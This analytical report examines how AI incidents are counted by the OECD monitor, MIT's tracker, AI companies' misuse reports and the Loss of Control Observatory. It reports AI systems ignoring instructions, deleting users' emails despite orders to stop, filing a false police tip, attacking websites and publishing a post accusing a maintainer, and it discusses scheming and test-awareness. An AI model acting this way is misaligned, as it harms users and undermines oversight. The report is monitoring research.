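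Entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can be dated later than the harm they involve. One dated 10 November 2026 reports that Australia will create an AI regulator. It is labelled an "incident" because the government was responding to a June breach of a health department website by an OpenAI agent. Another incident, dated two days later, is a lawsuit in which advocacy groups cite cyberattacks that AI systems had already carried out. A monthly chart would count both in November.

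### One entry for more than 300 cases

The monitor can also record many events as one incident. It created one incident for the August story about the Loss of Control Observatory's July count because the articles formed a single cluster. According to the OECD entry, the more than 300 cases included systems that lied, ignored instructions or escaped their users' control.

The monitor's statistics count those 300 cases as one incident, the same as the deleted lecture notes. The previous month's figure was a little over half as high. If a newspaper had reported that figure too, the monitor would have shown one incident in each month and no increase. The machine-written labels are also unreliable. The explanation under the entry refers to injury to persons, but the field for types of harm lists only psychological harm and harm to the public interest.

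In a count of news events, an entry may stand for thousands of harmful acts, for one, or for a news story about harm already recorded, and this is hard to avoid. The entries from mid-November include a deepfake network with over 3,000 videos, a survey of American workers whose employers had replaced them with AI, and four cases of cheating in Korean schools, each as a single event. Language models could fairly easily extract the number of cases an article mentions into a separate field, which would at least let researchers find the entries that cover many cases.

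### More reports, but a smaller share of AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time and finds that some shares rise, some come and go, and some decline.

The monthly average reportedly rose from 92 incidents and hazards in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar figure for 2025, about 330 a month. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), an article on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives a peak of 435 in one month at the start of 2026. The rate has probably risen a good deal since. The total went up by 76, or very roughly 38 a day, between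 two copies of the monitor's front page whose newest entries are dated 10 and 12 November 2026. The OECD's own description gives both "around 10" and "on average 30" a day, and the lower figure looks like a leftover from 2025.

Part of the rise between 2022 and 2025 may come from the change of method in November 2024. The OECD has been relabelling older entries with the language models to make the years comparable, but it had not finished when it wrote its description.

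The trend looks different when incidents and hazards are measured as a share of all AI events in the news. The monitor's developers described that share as stable early in 2026, and by November, according to the monitor's front page, it had fallen. This is a useful check on alarm, because it shows that coverage of harm was not growing faster than coverage of AI in general. It does not show that harm fell, since more news about subjects such as share prices and data centres would also lower the share. If 300 of 30,000 AI events in one month are incidents or hazards, and a year later 600 of 80,000 are, the share drops from 1% to 0.75% while the number doubles.

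Themes have the same problem, because their shares must add up to 100%. The share of incidents involving autonomous vehicles reportedly fell from about 18% to under 8%. If those percentages apply to the monthly averages for 2022 and 2025, the number of reports about autonomous vehicles went up.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and hazards per month | 92 | 324 |
| Share about autonomous vehicles | 18% | 8% |
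| Reports about autonomous vehicles per month | about 17 | about 26 |

Vehicles' share of the coverage fell because deepfakes and chatbots took up more of it. That share would have had to fall to about 5% before the number of vehicle reports stopped growing.

Judging whether the cars became more dangerous also requires knowing how far they drove. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing incident counts by measures of this kind. For vehicles, it uses the autonomous miles that companies report to California's motor vehicle department. For deepfakes, where nobody keeps such records, it estimates how many people have the tools from the number of users who have starred the main open-source programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. If autonomous mileage tripled between 2022 and 2025, a rise from 17 to 26 monthly reports would mean that reports per mile had roughly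 halved. The vehicles would then be safer per mile but cause more harm in total. A regulator deciding whether to license more of them needs the rate per mile, while a city planning its emergency services needs the total.

### The pull of newsworthy events

The contents of news-based databases depend on what journalists find interesting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a general bias in these databases towards dramatic events and reporting in English, which the AI Incident Database's editors also expect in their own. It also points out that raw counts mix the effects of media attention, growth in AI use, and the harm done per use.

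The kinds of AI incidents that journalists cover change over the years. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a preliminary study by three business students at George Washington University, used software to group the AI Incident Database's reports by subject. Accidents with robots formed a distinct group between 2015 and 2018, and then coverage of them declined sharply. By 2019 reporters had moved on to matters that affect more people, such as predictive policing, and from 2023 ChatGPT and other generative tools dominated coverage. Chen and colleagues interpreted the decline in robot stories as a change in journalists' focus, and nothing in the reports suggests that robots had stopped injuring people.

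Automation does not remove this bias, because the software starts from the same newspapers. It may reduce the preference for English, since Event Registry monitors news worldwide and the OECD ranks outlets within their own countries. The entries from one week in November 2026 include cases from Bulgaria, Indonesia, Serbia and Türkiye. An editor at the AI Incident Database had to go looking for Kosovo's deepfakes, whereas a program that monitors Kosovo's newspapers every day would not depend on someone thinking to look. But many scams rely on something familiar to people in one place, according to the AI Incident Database's (2026) roundup for February to April. Stories about such scams may appear only in a small regional outlet, or nowhere.

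Harms spread thinly over many people are among the least likely to get an ID in the AI Incident Database, and the OECD monitor captures them little better. They usually reach the news through a study or a lawsuit, and the monitor then records the study's publication as one incident.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports that the database's editors have filed and classifies each incident in five ways: severity for ten types of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, one of seven broad areas of risk, and one of 24 narrower areas. The results appear as interactive charts, which the 2026 World Disasters Report and *TIME* magazine have used.

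In June 2026 MIT published a test of how well models do this work. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified the same ten incidents, using only the filed reports. MIT measured how often they agreed, had them settle their differences, and then compared the classifications from eight models with the agreed answers.

For severity and legal risk level MIT used quadratic weighted kappa, a score that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

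kappa = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

The squared disagreement is 1 if one reviewer rates a harm 2 and the other rates it 3, and 9 if they rate it 1 and 4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers reached only 0.31 on severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale, and 0.56 on risk level under the AI Act.

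Several models matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, cause and broad area of risk with their original instructions. Classifying incidents under the AI Act was harder, and four of the eight models scored below zero, meaning they agreed with the reviewers less often than chance would predict. MIT had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every scheme.

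These results are weaker evidence for the tracker than they appear. Ten incidents are well under 1% of the database, and a single changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points on three of the five schemes. MIT also used the same ten incidents to develop the clearer instructions and to test them. It acknowledged this and plans to hold back a separate set of incidents for testing in a larger study.

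The comparison also favours the models, because MIT measured each model against the answers the reviewers had agreed on but measured the reviewers against each other. Each reviewer had helped to write the agreed answers, so either one would probably have scored higher against them than against the other reviewer. A fairer test would score the models and a third person, who had no part in the discussion, against the same answers.

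For the severity scores in the tracker's charts, matching the level of human agreement is a low standard, because two informed people who read the same reports often disagreed about how bad the harm was. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that exceeded that standard by the most, but it was also the least consistent of the eight. When MIT ran it three times on the same incident, its ratings agreed 69% of the time on average across the five schemes, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6.

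Random disagreement matters less across hundreds of incidents because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but a consistent tendency to rate harms too high or too low remains. Each model may have its own tendency, so replacing the model halfway through a series could make severity appear to jump when it had not. MIT intends to avoid this by reclassifying the entire database with the new model and instructions. Software can do this easily, while human reviewers would need months, which is perhaps the best argument for automating this step.

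### The tracker's dependence on its source

If the AI Incident Database stopped adding entries, the tracker would have nothing new to classify. It could still chart old incidents, but the most recent months would show none, and a casual reader might think incidents had stopped. Smaller interruptions also distort the tracker's charts. Chen and colleagues noted that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 and attributed the dip to a limitation in data collection, not to fewer incidents.

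That dip affects a widely repeated figure. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, wrote that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the database. Intake was low in 2022, so some of that growth is intake recovering. The later increase, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 according to Help Net Security, does not start from that low year, but it still depends on how much the editors had time to file.

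MIT could make the tracker more reliable by classifying the OECD's entries as well. If the two sources then showed different trends, researchers would know to look for a fault in one of them. MIT would first have to deal with the duplicates and hazards in the OECD's monitor, since at its 2025 rate the monitor adds nearly 3,900 entries a year, more than ten times the 362 that the AI Incident Database recorded.

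### Who pays

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supports the OECD's monitor, and the data processing runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The OECD's description of the method does not include the size of the foundation's support or an end date. The monitor's strongest financial protection is probably its host, a permanent organisation that member governments fund. The OECD can keep a cheap automated system running through a gap between grants more easily than a small charity can keep paying two editors. The monitor also depends on outside companies. Event Registry could change its prices or its selection of sources, and OpenAI could withdraw its models. Those models also help to decide whether stories about OpenAI count as incidents. There is no sign of bias in the company's favour, and the entry on the Australian breach has OpenAI's name in its title, but the OECD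 could easily check by running a sample of stories through another company's model.

Less is public about the MIT tracker's funding. According to the June report, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative paid for the work of one contributor, William Fowler, with support from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also gave the AI Incident Database one of its two recorded grants. If it turned to other causes, the database and the tracker, which depends on the database, could both lose funding.

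## Misuse reports by AI companies: voluntary and irregular

A database built from the news cannot record a scam until someone outside the scam notices it. The company whose chatbot the scammers use may notice much earlier. Anthropic made this point about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. A social network can detect one when the posts begin to circulate, but "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built", Anthropic wrote, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026).

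OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish accounts of AI misuse, but each decides which cases to make public and when.

### From a suspicious account to a public report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the steps its investigators follow. They learn of suspicious activity from automated detection tools, staff who enforce the company's rules, partners and public sources. They then examine the user's activity, try to identify the user, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. When they think it relevant, they also tell governments, other companies or the public.

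A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's investigators found a network of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Cambodia, whose users ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams. Some users kept records of staff debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention, so the users may themselves have been victims of trafficking. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and to the authorities. It published the case on 31 July 2026 and dated the disruption only to "earlier this year", so the delay between disruption and publication could be anything from a few weeks to seven months.

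What a company can see depends on its business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the group's own research, Google's Gemini chatbot, and investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that organisations hire after a break-in. Google can therefore describe attackers who used other companies' AI. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026), an annual review of all cyber threats in which AI is one theme, draws on security data on billions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly see what passes through their own models, along with tips and whatever offenders leave in public.

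Very little of this work becomes public. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, about two a month. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week just for taking part in attempts to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). A network can contain many accounts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but most of these accounts evidently never appear in a case study.

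### Publication dates since 2024

OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024. For the next two years they were mostly collections of separate cases, with titles such as *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The table lists the main ones alongside those of the other three companies.

| Company | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
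| OpenAI | February 2024 | start of public threat reporting |
| OpenAI | 9 October 2024 | trends from more than 20 operations |
| OpenAI | 21 February 2025 | collection of cases |
| OpenAI | 5 June 2025 | collection of ten cases |
| OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | collection of cases from the past quarter |
| OpenAI | 25 February 2026 | collection of seven cases |
| OpenAI | 10 June 2026 | two influence campaigns linked to China |
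| OpenAI | 31 July 2026 | one scam network |
| OpenAI | 25 August 2026 | one Russian influence campaign |
| OpenAI | 8 October 2026 | one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign |
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | attempts to copy its models |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025 | three threat reports |
| Anthropic | 3 June 2026 | study of 832 banned accounts |
| Anthropic | 10 September 2026 | cases in seven areas of harm |
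| Google | January 2025 | analysis of AI misuse |
| Google | 5 November 2025 | AI Threat Tracker |
| Google | 12 February 2026 | AI Threat Tracker |
| Google | 11 May 2026 | AI Threat Tracker |
| Microsoft | 27 November 2024 | short article on attackers' use of AI |
| Microsoft | 16 October 2025 | annual report on all cyber threats |
| Microsoft | 6 March 2026 | report on attackers' use of AI |
| Microsoft | 2026, exact date unclear | annual report on all cyber threats |

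From October 2024 to February 2026, OpenAI's reports came out between 104 and 141 days apart, which is fairly steady for a company without a public timetable. In mid-2026 it changed the format. The June report covers two campaigns on one theme, the July and August posts describe a single operation each, and the October report covers two operations that both used false identities. Before this change, OpenAI had republished one case from its October 2025 collection as a separate page, *Operation "Stop News"* (2025). The five publications from June to November 2026 came out 25 to 51 days apart.

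Shorter and more frequent posts should reduce the reporting lag, because a finished investigation no longer has to wait for six others. They also make it harder to compare kinds of misuse. The February 2026 collection covered both scams and influence operations, and concluded that using AI-generated content did not determine whether a campaign succeeded. The popularity of the posting accounts, or whether scammers paid for targeted advertisements, seemed to matter more. Between June and October OpenAI described five influence campaigns and one scam network. These counts do not show whether influence campaigns have become more common or OpenAI has chosen to write about them more often.

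Google went nine or ten months without an issue of its tracker in 2025 and has since published about once a quarter, with intervals of 99 and 88 days. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page also advertises an undated issue, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, which is probably the newest because it is at the top. Microsoft's annual report has the most predictable timing, but it covers cybercrime in general. Data Privacy and Security Insider gives the date and title of a March 2026 Microsoft report that deals specifically with AI. That report came out 15 months after the short article on the same subject.

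### Anthropic's ten-month interval

Anthropic calls its reports "regular", but the first four came at intervals of about five, three and ten months. Sources also count them differently. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO counted the September 2026 report as the third since March 2025, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names three earlier ones, which makes it the fourth.

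The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The public waited 283 days, or just over nine months, to read about any operation stopped on 1 December, and ten days for any stopped on 31 August. If cases were spread evenly over the period, the average wait was about 146 days, or nearly five months. These figures count from the day Anthropic intervened, so the full reporting lag also includes the time each operation ran before that. A lag that long gives a new kind of fraud time to spread before outsiders know to look for it.

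Anthropic published no threat report for ten months, but there is good evidence that it kept looking for misuse. The September cases span the whole period, and Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed accounts that Anthropic banned up to March 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They also wrote that the company shares technical details and findings with governments and other companies on an ongoing basis. Some of the information also reached the public through Microsoft. One of the September cases is a Russian espionage group that targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and Microsoft had described one of its methods in July.

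Private sharing quickly warns those who can act, but it doesn't help incident databases, academic researchers or small organisations that aren't included. It also leaves no public record, so outsiders can't tell how much sharing took place in a given month. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share information with others where appropriate, and each decides for itself what is appropriate.

Gaps in detection are worse than gaps in publication, because even the company does not know about the misuse. A company can fill a gap in publication by writing up old cases, as Anthropic did in September. Filling a gap in detection requires someone to go back through old records while they still exist, as Anthropic did with its test runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

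An outsider would need three dates for each case to tell the two apart: when the activity began, when the company noticed it and when it acted. The reports seldom give all three. For example, one attacker in Anthropic's September report used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under invented names since July 2025, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI was probably unaware of the campaign for some of the fifteen months between the first article and the report, and probably spent some of them investigating, but the dates do not show how long each period lasted.

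### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues came closer to statistics than the case reports do. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each user's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. This gave 13,873 observations. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 had used it to spread through a network after breaking in.

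Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, built from three parts:

risk score = threat the user poses + Claude's contribution to the harm + actual or potential impact

Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a user who builds working malware but has no known victim would score zero for impact and so zero overall. Guru and colleagues added the factors instead so that such users would stand out. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is, and a rise in the average would not mean that victims had lost more.

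In the study, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to more users asking for help with live break-ins. Both could well be true. The selection of accounts may also have changed, because they included only those with enough detail to classify. If investigators kept fuller notes on serious cases as the year went on, the share of serious cases in the study would rise even if their share of all bans did not.

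The percentages also don't show that the number of attackers using AI is growing, as the study claims. Suppose 500 of the accounts came from the first half of the year and 332 from the second. Then the number with medium risk or higher would have risen only from about 165 to 186, while the number with low risk fell from about 335 to 146, so the higher percentage would come mostly from the drop in low-risk accounts. Publishing the total number of hacking-related bans in each half-year, and how many the researchers left out, would show whether anything like this happened.

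Still, this is the most useful of the companies' publications for monitoring because it covers a fixed period, uses a public classification, and includes the accounts of ordinary offenders as well as those of spies. There is only one edition so far, but if Anthropic repeated it every year with the same selection rule, readers could follow a trend.

### What the case reports cannot show

Anthropic says the September cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. Selecting cases this way is sensible for warning people but not for measuring how common misuse is. Once a type of fraud becomes common, it is no longer novel, so it may disappear from the reports just as it begins to harm the most people. Counting the reported cases would then show a decline even as the harm grew.

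The companies also count different things. OpenAI writes about networks, operations and clusters of accounts, usually without saying how many accounts each contained, and CNA noted that OpenAI gave no number for its October report. Anthropic counted accounts in June and described groups of offenders in September. One September case covers several sets of criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, and one of their break-ins exposed the data of roughly 200 other organisations. The period covered can also be unclear. The introduction to Anthropic's September report refers to the past eight months and its section on hacking to the past six, but both give the dates as December 2025 to August 2026, which is nine months.

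These reports don't give the number of active users or conversations in each period, or measure how hard the company searched, so their figures can't be normalised. A rise in bans for fraud could simply reflect more customers or a better detection tool.

Estimates of harm often rest on what offenders write about their own activity. In its February 2026 collection, OpenAI described a Cambodian romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. Judging by the scammers' messages, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. It had more reason to doubt offenders' accounts in October, when it found that Russian operators were using ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. According to CNA, the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for.

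Influence campaigns are the exception, because they leave traces that others can check. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. It put the June 2026 campaigns in Category One, the August campaign at the lower end of Category Three and the Russian campaign from October in Category Five, its first rating that high. The operators of the October campaign said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that one such event took place and that a Polish news report about it prompted a Polish member of the European Parliament to comment. Because OpenAI chose which campaigns to write about,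 the rising scores may not reflect a trend.

Outside checks can also correct these ratings. In October 2024, OpenAI rated the Russian operation it called Stop News as Category Three, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two. Outsiders could not have checked a romance scam run through private messages in this way.

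### Misuse that no company sees

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer has no record of what these users type and no accounts to ban, so company reports cover almost none of the misuse of these models.

OpenAI's February 2026 collection includes a rare example of misuse outside the company's own products. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that ran on local machines.

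Something similar exposed the Russian operators in October. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told reporters that they had used AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught", according to KJZZ. Companies are therefore most likely to catch people who use a well-known chatbot carelessly. Offenders who move to open-weight models no longer appear in the reports, and the fall in cases could make the company's safeguards look successful.

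When offenders use several companies' models, each company sees only part of their activity. The Stop News operators used ChatGPT to write instructions for videos that they apparently made with other AI tools, and OpenAI could not confirm which ones. If two companies described the same operation under different names, a reader might count it twice.

### Why the companies select, and what they could standardise

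Anthropic says it publishes out of a sense of responsibility, and hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar patterns and give governments a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI likewise wants to help its industry and wider society identify and avoid threats. Unusual cases serve those aims better than repeated examples of a familiar scam. Detailed reports also take time to write. When writing about one fake research institute, OpenAI's investigators checked a sample of 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

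There is also a case for withholding some details, because offenders read the reports. The companies' stated reasons, however, are about why they publish. VIGINUM observed that the Stop News operators used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. This may be a success, but it also suggests that a detailed account of how investigators caught someone could teach others to avoid detection. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data for a related reason, so that readers could not identify the people behind the accounts.

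Neither argument applies to totals. A scammer learns nothing useful from the number of fraud accounts that a company banned last quarter. A stronger objection is that a company that searched harder would find more abuse, so its totals would make its product look more dangerous. The companies could reduce that problem by publishing at the same time, using the same categories, and noting any change in their detection methods.

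A company's choice of which cases to publish can reflect its own interests as well as the public's. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is devoted entirely to two campaigns that had attracted almost no attention. One spread complaints that AI data centres raise electricity prices, and the other had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Foreign attempts to steer debate about AI may deserve a report even when they fail, but readers cannot know how many equally small campaigns on other subjects OpenAI left out.

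None of the four companies appears to have proposed a fixed schedule or a shared format for misuse reports. The nearest thing is Anthropic's discussions with MITRE about adding attacks that AI carries out by itself to the ATT&CK catalogue, which has no ID numbers for them. Common labels would let readers match hacking cases across companies, but not other kinds of misuse. Anthropic also gave some of its results to the telecoms company Verizon for its 2026 annual report on data breaches. An established annual publication with its own deadline may make reporting more regular than any company's promise would, provided that Anthropic contributes again and others join in.

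A short quarterly report would take little work compared with the case studies. It could give the number of accounts banned for each type of misuse, the number of active users and, for every published case, the dates when the activity began, when the company noticed and when it acted. Companies already hold most of this information. Laws could require them to disclose some of it, but only for the events those laws cover. Until a company commits to a publication date, it can cut its investigations team or stop publishing, and the first several months without a report would look like a normal gap between reports.

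## The Loss of Control Observatory: a government-funded prototype that reads social media

Users also have records of how AI models behave, and some post screenshots when a system does something alarming. The Loss of Control Observatory searches for such posts on X (formerly Twitter) and counts the cases in which a system seems to have acted against its user's wishes. The Observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which describes it as a prototype. AISI funded its development.

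### Why news-based databases seemed too slow

The Centre's researchers wanted to study scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its user or developer did not intend. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs explain in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) that most of the evidence for scheming came from experiments. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and critics complained that some experimenters had set up artificial situations that encouraged bad behaviour. Experiments also can't show how often ordinary users encounter similar behaviour.

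Shaffer Shane and colleagues found incident databases unsuitable for filling that gap. Journalists rarely cover a coding tool that ignores an instruction, because the details are technical and there are no deaths. The databases also take days, weeks or months to add an event. Even the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. A government trying to contain a dangerous AI system might need to know within hours or minutes, while it could still have the model shut down or cut off from critical infrastructure.

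This criticism applies more to the AI Incident Database than to the OECD's daily monitor, but both can record an incident only after somebody publishes an account of it, which can take months. A user who saw the incident can post about it on X within minutes.

The Observatory relies on users posting about incidents, and often no user does. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes two such cases. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic disclosed it 83 days later. On 28 May, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, and the research lab Transluce reported the attempt to the government 123 days later. The intrusion into Hugging Face also had no user to post about it, because it happened during a company's internal test. An agent that hides its actions leaves its user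 with nothing to post, so the Observatory is fastest at finding failures that are easy to see, which are seldom emergencies.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues reasonably answer that a growing number of minor cases of agents ignoring instructions or taking more access than they need may warn of worse to come. The Observatory would then be useful for tracking that trend even if it never caught an emergency in progress, but it would have to measure the trend reliably.

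### From a post on X to a counted incident

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains it, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this.

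The Observatory's software finds cases like this in four steps.

1. It searches X for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. The search uses more than 1,000 keywords, from "sandbag" and "without permission" to "yikes".
2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant. Its instructions tell it to keep anything doubtful.
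3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the text and images of the remaining posts and scores each from 0 to 9.
4. The software merges posts about the same event and removes those about experiments.

A score of 2 means a claim has no evidence. A score of 3 or 4 means there is some evidence, but an ordinary error remains a plausible explanation. Incidents count if they score at least 5, which requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, with ordinary explanations less plausible. The evidence may still be partial, or the behaviour minor. A score of 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious, strategic and hidden behaviour. The instructions exclude jokes, advertisements, complaints about political bias, and cases where users deliberately provoked the behaviour.

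The first results cover 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts found by the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The matplotlib case scored 8, the highest score. Another 29 incidents scored 7, 152 scored 6, and 516 scored 5. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents only just qualified, so a slightly stricter model would have produced a much lower count.

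Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two expert reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, the measure MIT used for its tracker, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77. This comparison favours the model in the same way MIT's did. The sample is also far too small to measure rare errors, which matter here because only one screened post in 200 reached the threshold. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 reports would be false. However, a constant error rate would not explain a steep rise in reports, because false reports would grow only as fast as the number of posts.

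Removing duplicates was difficult. One story, about an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software compares the wording of posts and merges those that mention the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This wrongly combined six users' separate complaints about Claude deleting their data, and a later review split them up. The same review also split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, but the paper describes one as a round-up and two as follow-ups to cases already in the group, so the true number was probably two. These mistakes are small beside the total of 698 incidents, but the review covered only groups of three or more posts.

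### What the 4.9-fold rise rules out

The number of incidents rose sharply over the five months. To check whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with changes in the number of posts that passed screening and the number that mentioned AI alongside a negative reaction. Both periods in the table are 32 days long.

| | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Change |
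|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Incidents per 10,000 screened posts | 21 | 60 | 2.9-fold |

This normalisation is more careful than anything the news-based monitors do. If the rise had come only from more conversation about rogue AI, the last row would have stayed flat. A regression across all 152 days gives a similar result. Incidents grew by about 47% a month, and the coefficient implies growth of about 27% with the volume of both kinds of post held constant, so increased talk on X explains only part of the growth.

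Neither comparison includes the number of people using agents. Suppose an agent disobeys once in every 10,000 sessions and one in 100 of the affected users posts a screenshot. Then 65 million sessions a month would produce 65 posted incidents, and 319 million would produce 319, without any model becoming less obedient. General discussion of AI could grow 1.7-fold over the same period. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and several models built for long tasks were released during the period, so a large increase in use is likely.

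Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw. A post that describes an event vaguely scores 2, but a post with a clear screenshot of the same event can score 5. If developers learned during the winter that others took screenshots seriously, more events would have crossed the threshold even if the number of events had not increased. Dividing by all screened posts does not correct for this, because that total also includes the vague posts.

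Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and say that their method cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme. That would require knowing the total number of interactions, which only the AI companies have. Their result is good evidence that well-documented complaints grew faster than talk about the subject, but much weaker evidence that AI systems were becoming less controllable.

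### The July 2026 count

The Observatory's count nearly doubled in July 2026. The exact total, 306 incidents, comes from an unsigned Daily News digest, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which gives the rise as 93.67%. That implies 158 incidents in June.

The doubling owes much to a low starting point. Monthly counts had peaked in March and then fallen until June, according to *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. July's 306 incidents average 9.9 a day, almost exactly the rate between 9 February and 12 March. The Centre also reported 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, against 10.5 at the March peak, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This was a record, but the two rates correspond to 339 and 315 incidents, and totals of that size can easily differ by 25 through chance alone.

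In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI also disclosed the intrusion. The Observatory excludes events that happen during tests, so the intrusion itself should not have added to the count. Publicity could still have raised the count by making users more watchful and more willing to post. News coverage of the July figure did not give the number of posts screened that month, so July lacks the check that Shaffer Shane and colleagues made for the winter.

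The published numbers allow a rough test, assuming that incidents continued at June's rate of 5.3 a day until OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and that publicity caused everything above that rate. The first 20 days of July would then account for about 105 incidents and the last 11 days for about 200, or 18 a day. About 264 of the 339 incidents in the Centre's 30-day window would fall in July, leaving about 75 for the first week of August, or 11 a day.

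A rise that began in early July, before any of the announcements, fits the numbers more easily than one caused entirely by publicity. If publicity caused the whole rise, reports must have more than tripled almost overnight, then fallen by two-fifths in a week when AISI and Meta were making disclosures of their own. Counting from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July gives 14 reports a day instead of 18, which makes the rise less abrupt, but reports still fall in August. The calculation combines figures from two news sources and assumes a steady rate in early July, so a daily chart from the Observatory could overturn it.

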